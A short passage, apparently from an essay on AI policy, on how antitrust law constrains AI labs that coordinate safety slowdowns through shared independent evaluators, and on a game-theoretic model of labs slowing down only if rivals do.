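Independent evaluators can reduce the legal risk if they report publicly and each lab decides for itself how to respond. Holland & Knight notes that a lab can admit them without coordinating with its competitors. The risk rises if the labs promise a shared evaluator that they will all stop when one model fails, or if the evaluator privately passes one lab's plans to another. Courts can treat companies that coordinate through a common partner as members of a single conspiracy.

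Lawyers may still advise labs to say as little as possible about one another. This silence would do little harm if every lab had enough reason to slow down on its own. But in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab will slow down only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Without public pledges, it would have to guess their intentions from what they build and release.
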